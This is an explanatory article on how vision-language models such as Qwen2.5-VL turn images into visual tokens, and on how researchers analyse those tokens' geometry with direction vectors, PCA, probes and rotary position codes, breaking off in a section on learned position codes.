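# The Geometry of Visual Tokens in Vision-Language Models

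## What are visual tokens, and what does their geometry mean?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. For example, given a photo of a kitchen table, it can answer whether the cup is to the left of the plate. Most of these models are built around an ordinary language model, which works on lists of numbers, called vectors, and has no input for pixels. The image is therefore converted into a few hundred vectors, called visual tokens, which represent patches of the image.

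Each visual token is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The geometry of visual tokens is how these points are arranged: which ones sit close together, which differences between them point the same way, and along which directions they spread out most. Researchers hope this arrangement reveals how the model represents position, depth, colour, shape and object identity. Most of their work dates from 2025 and 2026. It requires access to a model's internal numbers, so nearly all of it is on models whose weights anyone can download, mostly those with 2 to 13 billion parameters. We don't know whether the much larger commercial models share the same geometry.

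### One image, from pixels to answer

Many of the studies use Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, so it makes a good worked example. The sizes below come from the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and apply to the 7-billion-parameter version with a 448-by-448-pixel image.

The model first cuts the image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. It then turns each of the 1,024 patches into a vector of 1,280 numbers.

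These vectors go into the vision encoder, a vision transformer (ViT) with 32 layers. The main operation in each layer is attention, in which every patch's vector receives information from other patches, with more coming from those whose "key" vector matches its "query" vector. In 28 of the layers, a patch can receive information only from patches in the same window, which is at most 8 by 8 patches. In the other four, it can receive information from the whole image. So the vector at the position of the cup's handle eventually contains a good deal of information about the rest of the cup, and probably some about the table.

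The connector, a small network between the encoder and the language model, then combines the patch vectors. It joins each 2 by 2 block of neighbouring vectors into one list of 5,120 numbers and maps that list to 3,584 numbers, the same length as the language model's word vectors. This turns the 1,024 patch vectors into 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

The language model combines these 256 tokens and the vectors for the words of the question into one sequence, which it runs through 28 layers. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the end of the prompt into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the first token of the answer.

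In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B also turn a 448 by 448 image into 256 tokens, with 4,096 and 3,840 numbers per token, respectively. The older LLaVA-1.5 passes on all 576 of its patch vectors without merging any.

Apart from the pixels, attention has no information about where a patch lies. If the patches were shuffled, a plain transformer would return the same vectors in the shuffled order. Designers therefore add a position code, and there are two common kinds. A learned absolute code is a table with one trained vector for each cell of the grid, and the model adds the matching vector to each patch before the first layer. A rotary code (RoPE) rotates each patch's query and key in every layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, so that the match between two patches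 depends on how many rows and columns separate them. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that InternVL3 uses a learned code in its encoder, Qwen2.5-VL a rotary code, and Qwen3-VL both. The language model then gives the visual tokens position numbers of its own. In Qwen2.5-VL these include separate numbers for height and width, while InternVL3 numbers the tokens in a single sequence.

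### Three places to measure

Papers speak of "visual tokens" or "image embeddings" for vectors taken from quite different points along this route. For the 448 by 448 image in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the options are:

| Where | Vectors | Numbers in each |
|---|---|---|
| After any of the 32 vision encoder layers | 1,024 | 1,280 |
| After the connector | 256 | 3,584 |
| After any of the 28 language model layers | 256 | 3,584 |

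A finding at one of these places need not hold at another, because the connector alone can substantially change which images are close together. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours in a large collection before and after the connector. Roughly half stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL's vectors became better at retrieving photos of the same bird species. The top match was right 10.7% of the time after the connector, against 4.2% before it, while LLaVA's accuracy fell from 8.3% to 6.2%. Qwen2.5-VL's connector seems to create a new arrangement that suits this task better, and a plot of the encoder's output would show little of it.

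Information can also seem to disappear at one stage of a model and return at a later one. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, took grayscale photos of objects that have a typical colour, such as bananas, and trained simple classifiers to identify the object and its typical colour from the vectors. In two models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, the classifiers did worse on the finished model's encoder than on the original encoder its developers had started from. Much of the accuracy returned inside the language model. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery for object identity happened at the connector. A third model, PaliGemma, showed hardly any loss. Someone who measured only the encoders of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl might have concluded that training had erased object information.

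Visual tokens change from layer to layer inside the language model, and the wording of the prompt can affect them if it comes before the image. Text can only influence what comes after it. In the usual format the image precedes the question, so the question doesn't affect the visual tokens, as Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Vocabulary*. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of putting text first, using a classifier that predicted from an object's visual tokens whether the query referred to that object. When the query came before the image, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. With no text before the image, or text without a goal, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

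Newer designs make these boundaries even less clear. Qwen3-VL feeds features from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), and *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar scheme in the Granite models. Measuring such a model "after the connector" misses the visual features added at later layers.

### Directions, angles and the linear hypothesis

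A vector has a length and a direction, and most of this research is about direction. The standard way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the cosine, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1.

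In 3,584 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about ±0.02, so it is unsurprising to find that two concepts have orthogonal vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early result of this kind in language models became much less convincing for this reason. Real hidden states are also spread unevenly, so a fair baseline has to come from the model's own vectors rather than random ones. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) raises a different concern, that each token deep in the encoder mixes content from many patches, which makes the cosine between two tokens a poor guide to what either one means.

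The idea that directions have meaning goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step changed the gender of a word. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to say that concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal space. Its strong version says that all the features a network uses are linear directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that this is almost certainly false for language models. Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. The weak version says only that some features are linear, which is almost impossible to disprove because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name one model, one location, one feature and one dataset.

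One cited example is a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear classifier applied to the network's vectors was only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's. The vectors did encode the stones linearly, but by whose they were, which the first test did not measure.

"Linear" also covers several different claims, which Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, pull apart. The weakest is separability: a flat boundary can divide the vectors for "two" from the vectors for "three". A stronger claim is that one direction v serves for every matched pair of images, so that

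vector("three") − vector("two") = α v

where the scale α may differ from pair to pair. Stronger still is additivity, which requires α to be the same every time, so that concepts combine by plain addition.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested the shared-direction claim in 46 vision encoders. For the step from two to three, they checked whether the differences between matched images lined up, using pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within one kind of picture, the differences lined up better than chance in every case. Between kinds, they did so in only 47% of comparisons, and in 18% for "dry" to "wet". In one encoder trained to classify images, the direction found with fingers had an average cosine of 0.59 with other finger pairs and 0.03 with dot pairs. SigLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, did better, with a cosine of 0.54 between its direction for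 dots and sphere pairs. For transformers, these tests used one summary vector per image, so the numbers may not apply to individual visual tokens. They are still a good reason to doubt, until someone checks, that a "left" direction found in simple synthetic scenes also exists in photographs.

### What a model holds and what it uses

Three tools come up again and again. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from internal vectors; in *Line of Sight* (2025) it is a single linear layer on the hidden states of LLaVA-NeXT. An ablation removes or scrambles part of the model's internal information to see whether the answer breaks. Steering changes the vectors along a chosen direction to see whether the answer follows. Savietto and colleagues, for instance, measure how much of each token h lies along a "red" direction r, take that amount out, and put the same amount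 back along a "blue" direction b:

h′ = h − (h · r) r + (h · r) b

After this edit, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue.

A probe can show that information is present in a readable form, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, rotated pictures in steps of one degree and fitted linear regressions to the encoders' output. The regressions recovered the angle to within 3 degrees on average. But when Qwen2.5-VL 7B itself was asked how far a photo of a dog had turned, it answered "90" for 142 of 180 rotations. The regression task was easy, because a new regression was fitted to each picture and most test angles were within a degree or two of a training example. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder's output varies smoothly with rotation, but not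 that all pictures share one "orientation" direction. The lack of a shared direction might be part of why the language model can't use the information.

Counting experiments show a similar pattern. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) paired ordinary images with edited ones, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Across 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL 3B counted correctly on 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. Yet in about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number for an edited image, a probe at some middle layer favoured the true count. Zhou and colleagues then copied the hidden state at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, from the run on the edited image into the run on the ordinary one. Copying a late layer's state moved the scores towards the edited count, but copying a middle layer's state had almost no effect.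 This suggests that the answer is determined in the late layers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rest of the prompt still carried the ordinary image and later layers could read it back in.

A failed probe also proves little, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, as Chen and colleagues note about the encoders in their study.

Interventions give more direct evidence of what a model uses. An ablation tests whether the model needs a signal. Steering the signal, or replacing it with the one from a different image, tests whether that change is enough to produce a new answer. Either kind of intervention can mislead, because an edit can change answers just by damaging the input. This happens often when a question has only two possible answers, which is why Cui and colleagues compare their mirrored position codes with randomly scrambled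 ones.

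## How are image tokens pooled into direction vectors and analysed with PCA?

To study how a model represents "left", researchers need one vector that captures "left" and as little else as possible. A single visual token carries too much other information. For example, a token on a cup also reflects the cup's colour, the lighting and nearby objects. Researchers usually average many vectors, which they call mean pooling, to reduce these accidental details, then subtract a second average to remove whatever the two averages have in common.

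Studies differ in what goes into the two averages, which determines what the resulting vector can show. Two of the four main methods average visual tokens. The other two average hidden states of text, so their vectors reflect how the language model has processed the image and don't directly describe the visual tokens.

### Averaging visual tokens

The simplest recipe compares two objects in the same image. Li and colleagues apply it to photos from the What's Up dataset in which object A is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind object B. They take the visual tokens after Qwen2.5-VL's connector and, for each relation r, compute

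v(r) = mean(tokens of A) − mean(tokens of B)

They call the result a direction vector. The subtraction cancels whatever both objects' tokens share, such as the overall lighting, but leaves the difference between the objects themselves. If A is a mug and B is a plate, v(left) contains "mug minus plate" as well as any trace of "left of". This is harmless if the same mug and plate appear in all four relations, because every vector then contains the same object difference. But if the objects change from one relation to the next, the object difference can outweigh the spatial signal.

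An object in these photos can cover from tens of patches to over a hundred. For each object, Li and colleagues pick a random half of its tokens, average those, and repeat this 100 times. If an object has fewer than 20 patches, they use all its tokens every time. With four relations, this gives 400 direction vectors for the PCA.

The second recipe is for properties such as colour and shape. Savietto and colleagues average the relevant tokens over many images of a concept c and subtract a global mean:

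v(c) = μ(c) − μ(all)

They then scale the result to length 1 and call it a concept vector. For "red square" they made 81 images, each showing one red square at a different place on a white background. They did this for all 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes, making 2,916 images in total. Because every combination appears at the same 81 places, position should largely cancel. Anything common to all the images, such as the presence of a shape, should also largely cancel.

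A concept vector depends on which other concepts are in the set. The vector for "red" describes how red differs from the average of the six colours, and adding pink to the set would change it.

Savietto and colleagues' formula subtracts the global mean from each concept's mean, but they describe this as a projection onto the space orthogonal to the global mean. The two operations can give different results. If the global mean is (4, 0, 0) and a concept's mean is (5, −1, 0), subtraction gives (1, −1, 0), while projection gives (0, −1, 0).

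### Comparing text and answer states

The third recipe leaves the image alone and changes the question. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, ask a model "Is A to the left or right of B?" and then "Is B to the left or right of A?" about the same photo. They take the hidden state at the end of each prompt and compute the delta vector

δ = h(second question) − h(first question)

Since both questions are about the same image, most of what is specific to that image should cancel, leaving the effect of flipping the correct answer and some effect of naming the objects in a different order. Min and colleagues use one layer per model, such as layer 28 of 36 in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Their photos come from EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of spatial questions. Its depth questions ask the model to choose among four objects, so for "far" and "close" the researchers pair the correct object with one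 of the other three, chosen at random.

This recipe makes opposite relations point in opposite directions almost automatically. Suppose the hidden state is the image's content plus a vector u(left) when the answer is "left", or u(right) when it is "right". The delta vector is then u(right) − u(left) if A is on the left, and the negative of that if A is on the right. This holds for any two vectors, even orthogonal ones. Min and colleagues report cosines near −1 between the average delta vectors of opposite relations, but any model in which the swap has a consistent effect would produce them.

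Their measure of axis coherence is more informative. They reverse the sign of the delta vectors for one of the two relations, so that all of them should point the same way, and then take the average cosine over all pairs:

coherence = average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over all pairs i < j

The result is 1 if every swap moves the hidden state in the same direction and about 0 if the directions are unrelated. Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 0.37 for left–right but 0.04 for far–close. At 0.04, a typical delta vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the average delta vector. So an average over many images can be a clear, stable direction even when the individual vectors align only weakly with it.

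Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, provide the fourth recipe, which uses the words that name the objects. They placed 55 rendered 3D objects, in various pairs, on a 4 by 4 grid over random backgrounds, which gave 86,400 images. They then proceeded as follows:

1. For each object o at row i and column j, take the hidden state φ(o, i, j) of the object's name in the question. If the model splits the name into pieces, use the last one, such as "ometer" in "thermometer".
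2. Subtract that object's average over the 16 positions: Δ(o, i, j) = φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o). This removes the meaning of the word.
3. Average Δ(o, i, j) over all objects to get the spatial ID, Δ(i, j).
4. To get a horizontal axis, take every pair of columns in the same row, subtract the spatial ID on the left from the one on the right, and average all these differences. Do the same with rows for a vertical axis.

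With four columns, the last step is equivalent to adding them up with weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3. The axis is therefore proportional to the slope of the best-fitting line through the four columns. Kang and colleagues plot the 16 spatial IDs along the two axes and get an approximate grid in many models.

The averaged spatial IDs could form a grid even if objects didn't share one code for position. If each object had its own unrelated "rightward" direction, the average of 55 such directions would still be about 13% as long as each one, and the averaged spatial IDs would form a perfect grid along it. One of Kang and colleagues' checks is evidence against this possibility. Axes computed from their largest set of object pairs explained about half or more of the variance in spatial IDs from much smaller sets, far more than they would have if the directions were unrelated.

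### PCA step by step

All these vectors have thousands of entries, so researchers need a way to plot them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For n vectors with d numbers each, it works like this:

1. Stack the vectors as the rows of an n by d table, compute the mean row and subtract it from every row. This is called centring.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to the centred table X: X = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions of length 1, called principal components. The diagonal of S holds a singular value s for each of them, from largest to smallest.
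3. Project each centred vector x onto component k by computing x · vₖ. The results for the first two components are the coordinates in a two-dimensional plot.
4. Compute each component's share of the variance, which is sₖ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values.

A small example with three-dimensional vectors shows what centring does. Let

left = (4, −1, 0)
right = (4, 1, 0)
front = (4, 0, −1)
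behind = (4, 0, 1)

The first number is the same for all four directions and represents everything that doesn't depend on the relation. It dominates the raw cosines, which are 15/17 (0.88) for left and right and 16/17 (0.94) for left and front. Judged by these cosines alone, all four directions look nearly the same.

The mean is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, −1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1). After this subtraction, left and right have a cosine of −1, and left and front have a cosine of 0. The singular values are √2, √2 and 0, so the first two components each carry 50% of the variance, and a two-dimensional plot shows all of it as a cross.

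The example also shows why the orientation of a PCA plot is arbitrary. The sign of a component has no meaning, so "left" may appear on the right-hand side. The first two components also explain equal shares of the variance here, so any rotation of them is just as valid, and the cross might appear as an X.

PCA finds the largest variation without using the labels, so if the objects differ more than the relations do, the first components will separate mugs from candles. Researchers also have to choose a layer. For NVILA-Lite 2B, Min and colleagues computed their measures at layer 20 but drew the PCA plots at layer 25, where the clusters were easier to tell apart. That is fine for an illustration, but the plots make the separation look clearer than it is at layer 20. Their ranking of models by far–close coherence changed little when they picked layers at random from the plausible range 1,000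 times, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

### Patterns that PCA creates unaided

Centring makes the vectors add up to zero, so with only two groups, the two centred averages always point in opposite directions. This happens whether the groups are "left" and "right" or unrelated words such as "cup" and "Tuesday". An analysis of two groups therefore can't show that the model treats them as opposites.

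When the centred averages of k groups have equal length, their pairwise cosines have a mean of −1/(k − 1). This is −1/3 for four groups and −0.2 for six colours. The six cosines in the cross above are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which also have a mean of −1/3. The cross is special because two pairs account for the entire negative total.

The natural comparison is four groups with no special relationship. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors of similar length are nearly orthogonal and so nearly the same distance apart. Four equally distant points form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces, and after centring every pair has a cosine of −1/3. For example:

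left = (1, 1, 1)
right = (−1, −1, 1)
front = (1, −1, −1)
behind = (−1, 1, −1)

If we drop the third coordinate, as a two-dimensional plot might, left lands at (1, 1), right at (−1, −1), front at (1, −1) and behind at (−1, 1). This looks like a perfect cross, with left opposite right and front opposite behind, although no two of the four points are opposite in three dimensions. In an exact tetrahedron, each component accounts for a third of the variance, so PCA does not favour this view over any other. But if the points are even slightly flatter along the third direction, the first two components give exactly this view.

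The angle between the two axes also doesn't distinguish a tetrahedron from a real cross, because the axes are orthogonal in both. In the tetrahedron, left minus right is (2, 2, 0) and front minus behind is (2, −2, 0). The difference is that the midpoint between left and right is also the midpoint between front and behind in a cross, while in a tetrahedron the two midpoints are some distance apart, along the direction that the plot leaves out.

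The third component's share of the variance shows how flat the shape is. The table shows what happens as we flatten the tetrahedron into a cross, which leaves the two-dimensional plot unchanged.

| Third component's share | Centred left–right cosine | Centred left–front cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.80 | −0.10 |
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.00 |

A paper that shows a cross should therefore also report the centred cosines in the full space and the third component's share of the variance. It should compute that share from the four group averages, because using hundreds of individual vectors would also include the variance within each group.

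PCA can also act as a filter. In a second method for finding concept vectors, Savietto and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 36 combinations of colour and shape, ran PCA on the 36 probe vectors, and kept only the first 10 components. Ten dimensions are enough if colour and shape combine by addition. The six centred colour averages add up to zero, so they span at most five dimensions, and the same is true of the six shape averages. The filtered vectors were better for steering than the raw ones in all three models. They aren't evidence that the model needs only 10 dimensions, though, because the filter imposes that limit.

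### How close to zero counts as orthogonal?

Random directions in a space with this many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Their cosines in d dimensions have a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B that is 0.017, so about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.033 and 0.033. Finding that left–right is orthogonal to front–behind therefore rules out strong overlap between them, but it doesn't show that the model has organised space into perpendicular axes.

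The baseline of 0.017 applies only to vectors that have no shared part and spread evenly in all directions. Adding the same vector to a set of random vectors of equal length raises their typical cosine from 0 to 0.5. A shared part is also why left and front had a raw cosine of 0.94 in the example, even though the parts that differed were orthogonal. Centring removes the shared part, but it also pushes the expected cosine below zero when there are only a few groups.

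Uneven spread also makes large cosines more common. If most of the variation lies in about 50 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosines is about 1/√50, or 0.14. A cosine of 0.1 would then be unremarkable, although it is six standard deviations from zero under the simple baseline.

Researchers can get a baseline from the model's own vectors by randomly shuffling the labels "left", "right", "front" and "behind" among the photos, recomputing the four averages and their cosines, and repeating this many times. The real cosines should differ clearly from the shuffled ones. Researchers need to shuffle labels between whole photos rather than individual tokens, because tokens from one photo resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the label.

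### Resampled patches are not new images

Li and colleagues produce their 100 vectors per relation by repeatedly drawing tokens from the same objects, so the vectors are not 100 independent observations of "left". Two random halves of an object's tokens share half their members on average, so their averages are bound to be close. For an object with 100 tokens, the average of a random half is typically only a tenth as far from the full average as a single token is.

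If we took four unrelated photos and redrew the tokens in each 100 times, PCA would almost certainly show four tight, well-separated clusters, which might form a cross for the reasons above. Redrawing them 10,000 times would make the clusters denser but give no information about a fifth photo. Tight clusters therefore aren't evidence that "left" has the same direction in different photos. To test that, we have to look at how the clusters lie relative to one another and whether new photos give the same arrangement.

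Separate images are also not always independent samples. Savietto and colleagues' 81 images of a red square use nine basic positions with small shifts around each, always with the same shade of red and the same white background. The images sample position well but don't vary in shade or lighting, so only a test on other images, such as the researchers' own steering of real photos, can show whether the vector for "red" works more widely. Min and colleagues' delta vectors are closer to independent samples because they come from questions about many different photos.

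The best check is to compute the direction with whole photos, or preferably whole pairs of objects, left out, and then measure its cosine with the vectors from the omitted data. The direction from "two" to "three" that Sonthalia and colleagues found with pictures of fingers would have failed such a test on pictures of dots.

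## Why might "left" and "right" be opposite directions?

The way a model encodes position could by itself make "left" and "right" opposite directions. Li and colleagues argue this for 2D RoPE, the rotary position code in Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder. They derive the output of a drastically simplified encoder for two objects, A and B, and find that moving A from the left of B to the right reverses one part of the output and leaves the rest unchanged. The derivation explains well how left and right can differ at all, but it doesn't show that every pair of objects shares one "left" direction.

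### How rotation encodes position

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates a pair belonging to column m by an angle mθ, where θ is a fixed constant. When a query (q₁, q₂) in column m meets a key (k₁, k₂) in column n, the match between them, which is their dot product after rotation, is

D cos((m − n)θ) + S sin((m − n)θ)

D = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂
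S = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁

The match depends only on the difference between the two patches' columns. The cosine is the same for equal steps to the left and right, but the sine changes sign, so only the S term depends on which side the query is on. If the unrotated query and key point the same way, S is zero and the match is the same on both sides.

2D RoPE uses half of the pairs for columns and the other half for rows. A rotation works for any grid, whereas a learned table has a fixed number of cells. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) switched to 2D RoPE as part of letting the model take images of any resolution.

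### Two patches and one attention step

Li and colleagues shrink each object to a single patch and ignore the rest of the image. They use four dimensions, the minimum for 2D RoPE, with one pair for columns and one for rows. Each patch also has a value vector, the content it passes to patches that attend to it. The output at A is the sum of two value vectors, v_A and v_B, weighted by the matches.

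Suppose A is m columns from B in the same row, and let φ = mθ. Then

output of A on the left = W v_A + (D cos φ − S sin φ + Y) v_B
output of A on the right = W v_A + (D cos φ + S sin φ + Y) v_B

W is the match between A's query and its own key, and Y is the match between A's query and B's key in the row pair. Neither depends on which side A is on. The two outputs differ only in the sign of S sin φ.

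For example, take q_A = (1, 0.2) and k_B = (1, 0.4) for the column pair, with a rotation of 1 radian. Then D = 1.08 and S = 0.2, so

D cos φ = 1.08 × 0.540 = 0.58
S sin φ = 0.2 × 0.841 = 0.17

The column part of B's weight is therefore about 0.42 when A is on the left and 0.75 when A is on the right. The offsets from the common value of 0.58 are opposite (−0.17 and +0.17), but the full contributions, 0.42 v_B and 0.75 v_B, point in the same direction.

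The difference arises because the query is 10.5 degrees behind the key before rotation. Putting A on the left rotates the query another 57.3 degrees back, which widens the gap to 67.8 degrees. Putting A on the right rotates it 57.3 degrees forward, past the key, which leaves a gap of only 46.8 degrees. A smaller gap means a better match, so the query matches the key better when A is on the right.

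### From outputs to direction vectors

The next step is to subtract B's output from A's, which gives the direction vector. B's output contains its own sine term, with a coefficient S′ from B's query and A's key. The result is

v(left) = C − sin φ (S′ v_A + S v_B)
v(right) = C + sin φ (S′ v_A + S v_B)

C contains everything that is the same on both sides, including most of the difference between the objects themselves. The two vectors are exact opposites only if C is zero. Mirroring the encoder's column numbers, as Cui and colleagues do, would turn one formula into the other.

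Any two vectors are opposite when measured from their midpoint, so the plus and minus signs alone mean little. The derivation is informative because we can use it to work out what the midpoint and the offsets consist of, and so how left and right should relate to other directions.

For "behind", Li and colleagues place A above B in the same column, at a rotation angle ψ. Now the column pair has no difference to encode, and the sine term comes from the row pair:

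v(behind) = C₂ − sin ψ (U′ v_A + U v_B)

U and U′ are the row-pair versions of S and S′, and "in front" has a plus sign. (One formula in the published appendix has the wrong sign on these sine terms, and a later one labels the same vector "front". Neither slip affects the argument.)

C and C₂ differ only through cosines, which are close to 1 for small angles. At 0.1 radians, the cosine is 0.005 less than 1, while the sine is 0.1, so the midpoint between left and right should nearly coincide with the midpoint between front and behind, as in a cross. At 1 radian, the cosine is 0.46 less than 1, so the midpoints could be far apart. Li and colleagues looked for the predicted cross by running PCA on vectors from photos.

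### Different dimensions, but not perpendicular outputs

Left–right and front–behind use different dimensions of the queries and keys. Li and colleagues expect this to make the two axes easy for the model to separate, but they say the direction vectors are "not strictly orthogonal". One obstacle is the common terms C and C₂. Another is that the match between a query and a key is a single number that sums contributions from the column and row pairs, so the separation between the pairs is lost.

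Suppose the row pair in the example has the same numbers as the column pair, and A is equally far from B in both arrangements. The weight on v_B is then

left: 0.42 + 1.08 = 1.50
behind: 1.08 + 0.42 = 1.50

So A's output is identical for "left" and "behind". All four of A's possible outputs lie along one line because only the amount of v_B changes. Subtracting B's output adds a second dimension, v_A, but the algebra doesn't make the two axes perpendicular in the resulting plane.

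Real encoders can get around this because each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. If some heads respond mostly to columns and others mostly to rows, their outputs can carry the two axes separately. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) found some such specialisation in stand-alone image encoders. They switched off the rotations in the first six layers, kept them on in the last six, and measured how much position information returned. They then repeated the test with one head's rotations off throughout. In one encoder, leaving them off in head 6 reduced the recovery of row information by 5.2 percentage points and that of column information by only 0.1. This supports a multi-head explanation, which goes beyond Li and colleagues' single-head derivation.

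### Does every pair of objects share the same "left"?

The reversing part of the direction vector is S′ v_A + S v_B, and all four of these quantities depend on the objects. The direction for "left" could therefore be different for a mug and a plate than for a candle and a book.

The sign of S can also change. If another pair of objects has q_A = (1, 0.4) and k_B = (1, 0.2), S becomes −0.2, and the weights from the example swap, with 0.75 for left and 0.42 for right. A later layer couldn't determine which side A was on from the weight alone, without information about the objects.

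Different objects share a direction only if training gives S and S′ consistent signs across objects and the value vectors have a substantial part in common. The rotation formula doesn't imply either condition.

### What the simplifications leave out

| Simplification | What it leaves out in Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|
| One patch per object | Objects that cover tens of patches or more, at many different distances from each other |
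| No background | All the other patches, including those at the edges of the image |
| One head with four dimensions | 16 heads per layer with 80 dimensions each, so 20 pairs for columns and 20 for rows |
| No softmax | The step that makes all weights positive and makes them add up to 1 |
| No output projection | The matrix that mixes the heads' results |
| One attention step | The other operations in each layer, the remaining layers and the connector |

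With softmax, a larger weight on B means a smaller weight on A, so the change from left to right runs along v_B − v_A. This change no longer equals the simple sine term, but the two sides still differ.

The formulas leave out the background, so they contain only A's position relative to B. An encoder can also work out where a patch lies in the whole image. Mannes and colleagues trained probes on four rotary encoders to read a patch's row and column from its hidden state a third of the way through the encoder. The probes were 95–100% accurate for patches at the image border and 14–56% accurate for those in the interior, so the encoders seem to use the edges as reference points. In a photo of two objects, the one on the left is usually also nearer the left edge, so a vector for "left of B" may partly encode "on the left of the image".

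The single attention step also fits Qwen2.5-VL poorly, because two objects in different windows can exchange information directly only in the four layers with global attention.

Having several rotation speeds creates a problem that does not appear in the small model. In a pair that rotates by 1 radian per patch, the sine is 0.91 at a distance of two patches but −0.76 at four. An object two patches to the right therefore shifts the match in the same direction as an object four patches to the left. The sine keeps the same sign for every distance to the right only in pairs that rotate less than half a turn across the image, but the sines of those pairs are tiny at short distances.

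### Making the positional signal larger

Li and colleagues argue that the sine terms are small compared with the common terms, which could explain some of the errors models make about left and right. In the example, if Y is also 1.08, the sine term is about a tenth of the rest of B's weight.

The paper's stated reason is that sines and cosines are less than 1. That can't be the whole explanation, because cosines also multiply some of the common terms. Slow rotation and a small S are better reasons.

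To support the claim, they split the match between each query and key into a column half and a row half, put both through one softmax, and averaged the resulting attention from A to B. They used Qwen2-VL 2B and the What's Up B photos. When A was to the left or right of B, the row half received about 1.5 times as much attention as the column half, which encodes the relation.

This is weak evidence that the sine term is small. The column half contains D cos φ as well as S sin φ, and the measurement doesn't separate them. The row half also contributes more when both objects are at the same height, because their row rotations are equal and don't weaken the match. In the example, equal halves would contribute 1.08 for rows and an average of 0.58 for columns even without a sine term.

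The slow pairs are a more convincing part of the argument. The standard rotation speed for pair i, in a head with d dimensions, is

θᵢ = 10,000^(−2i/d)

At the slow end, the speed is about 0.0001 radians per patch. The sines for objects 50 patches to the left and 50 to the right then differ by only 0.01. Li and colleagues' remedy, called RoPE scaling, multiplies each speed by

g(i) = 1 + α(2i/d)^p

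With α = 99 and p = 8, the values chosen for a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL 2B, the fastest pairs hardly change, the middle ones speed up by about 40%, and the slowest become 100 times faster. This increases the difference from 0.01 to 0.96.

This raised Qwen2-VL 2B's score on What's Up B from 53.16% to 58.25% without any training. The gains on the six other spatial tests were smaller, from 0.06 to 2.66 percentage points. The 7B version gained between 0.32 and 1.60 points on the seven tests. These are best-case figures, because Li and colleagues tuned α and p separately for each benchmark.

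They also fine-tuned both models on 60,000 spatial examples, with and without scaling. Fine-tuning alone brought the 2B model to 61.52% on What's Up B, and scaling added another 1.96 points. For the 7B model, scaling changed scores by between −0.92 and +0.90 points. So scaling may help a little, especially in the smaller model. That doesn't confirm the diagnosis, though, because faster rotation changes the cosine terms as well as the sine terms.

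### A simpler route with learned codes

A learned absolute code makes opposite directions easier to explain, because the encoder simply adds it to the patches. Let a and b be the content of the two objects, and p₁ and p₂ the codes for two places. Then

A in place 1, B in place 2: (a + p₁) − (b + p₂) = (a − b) + (p₁ − p₂)
after swapping places: (a + p₂) − (b + p₁) = (a − b) − (p₁ − p₂)

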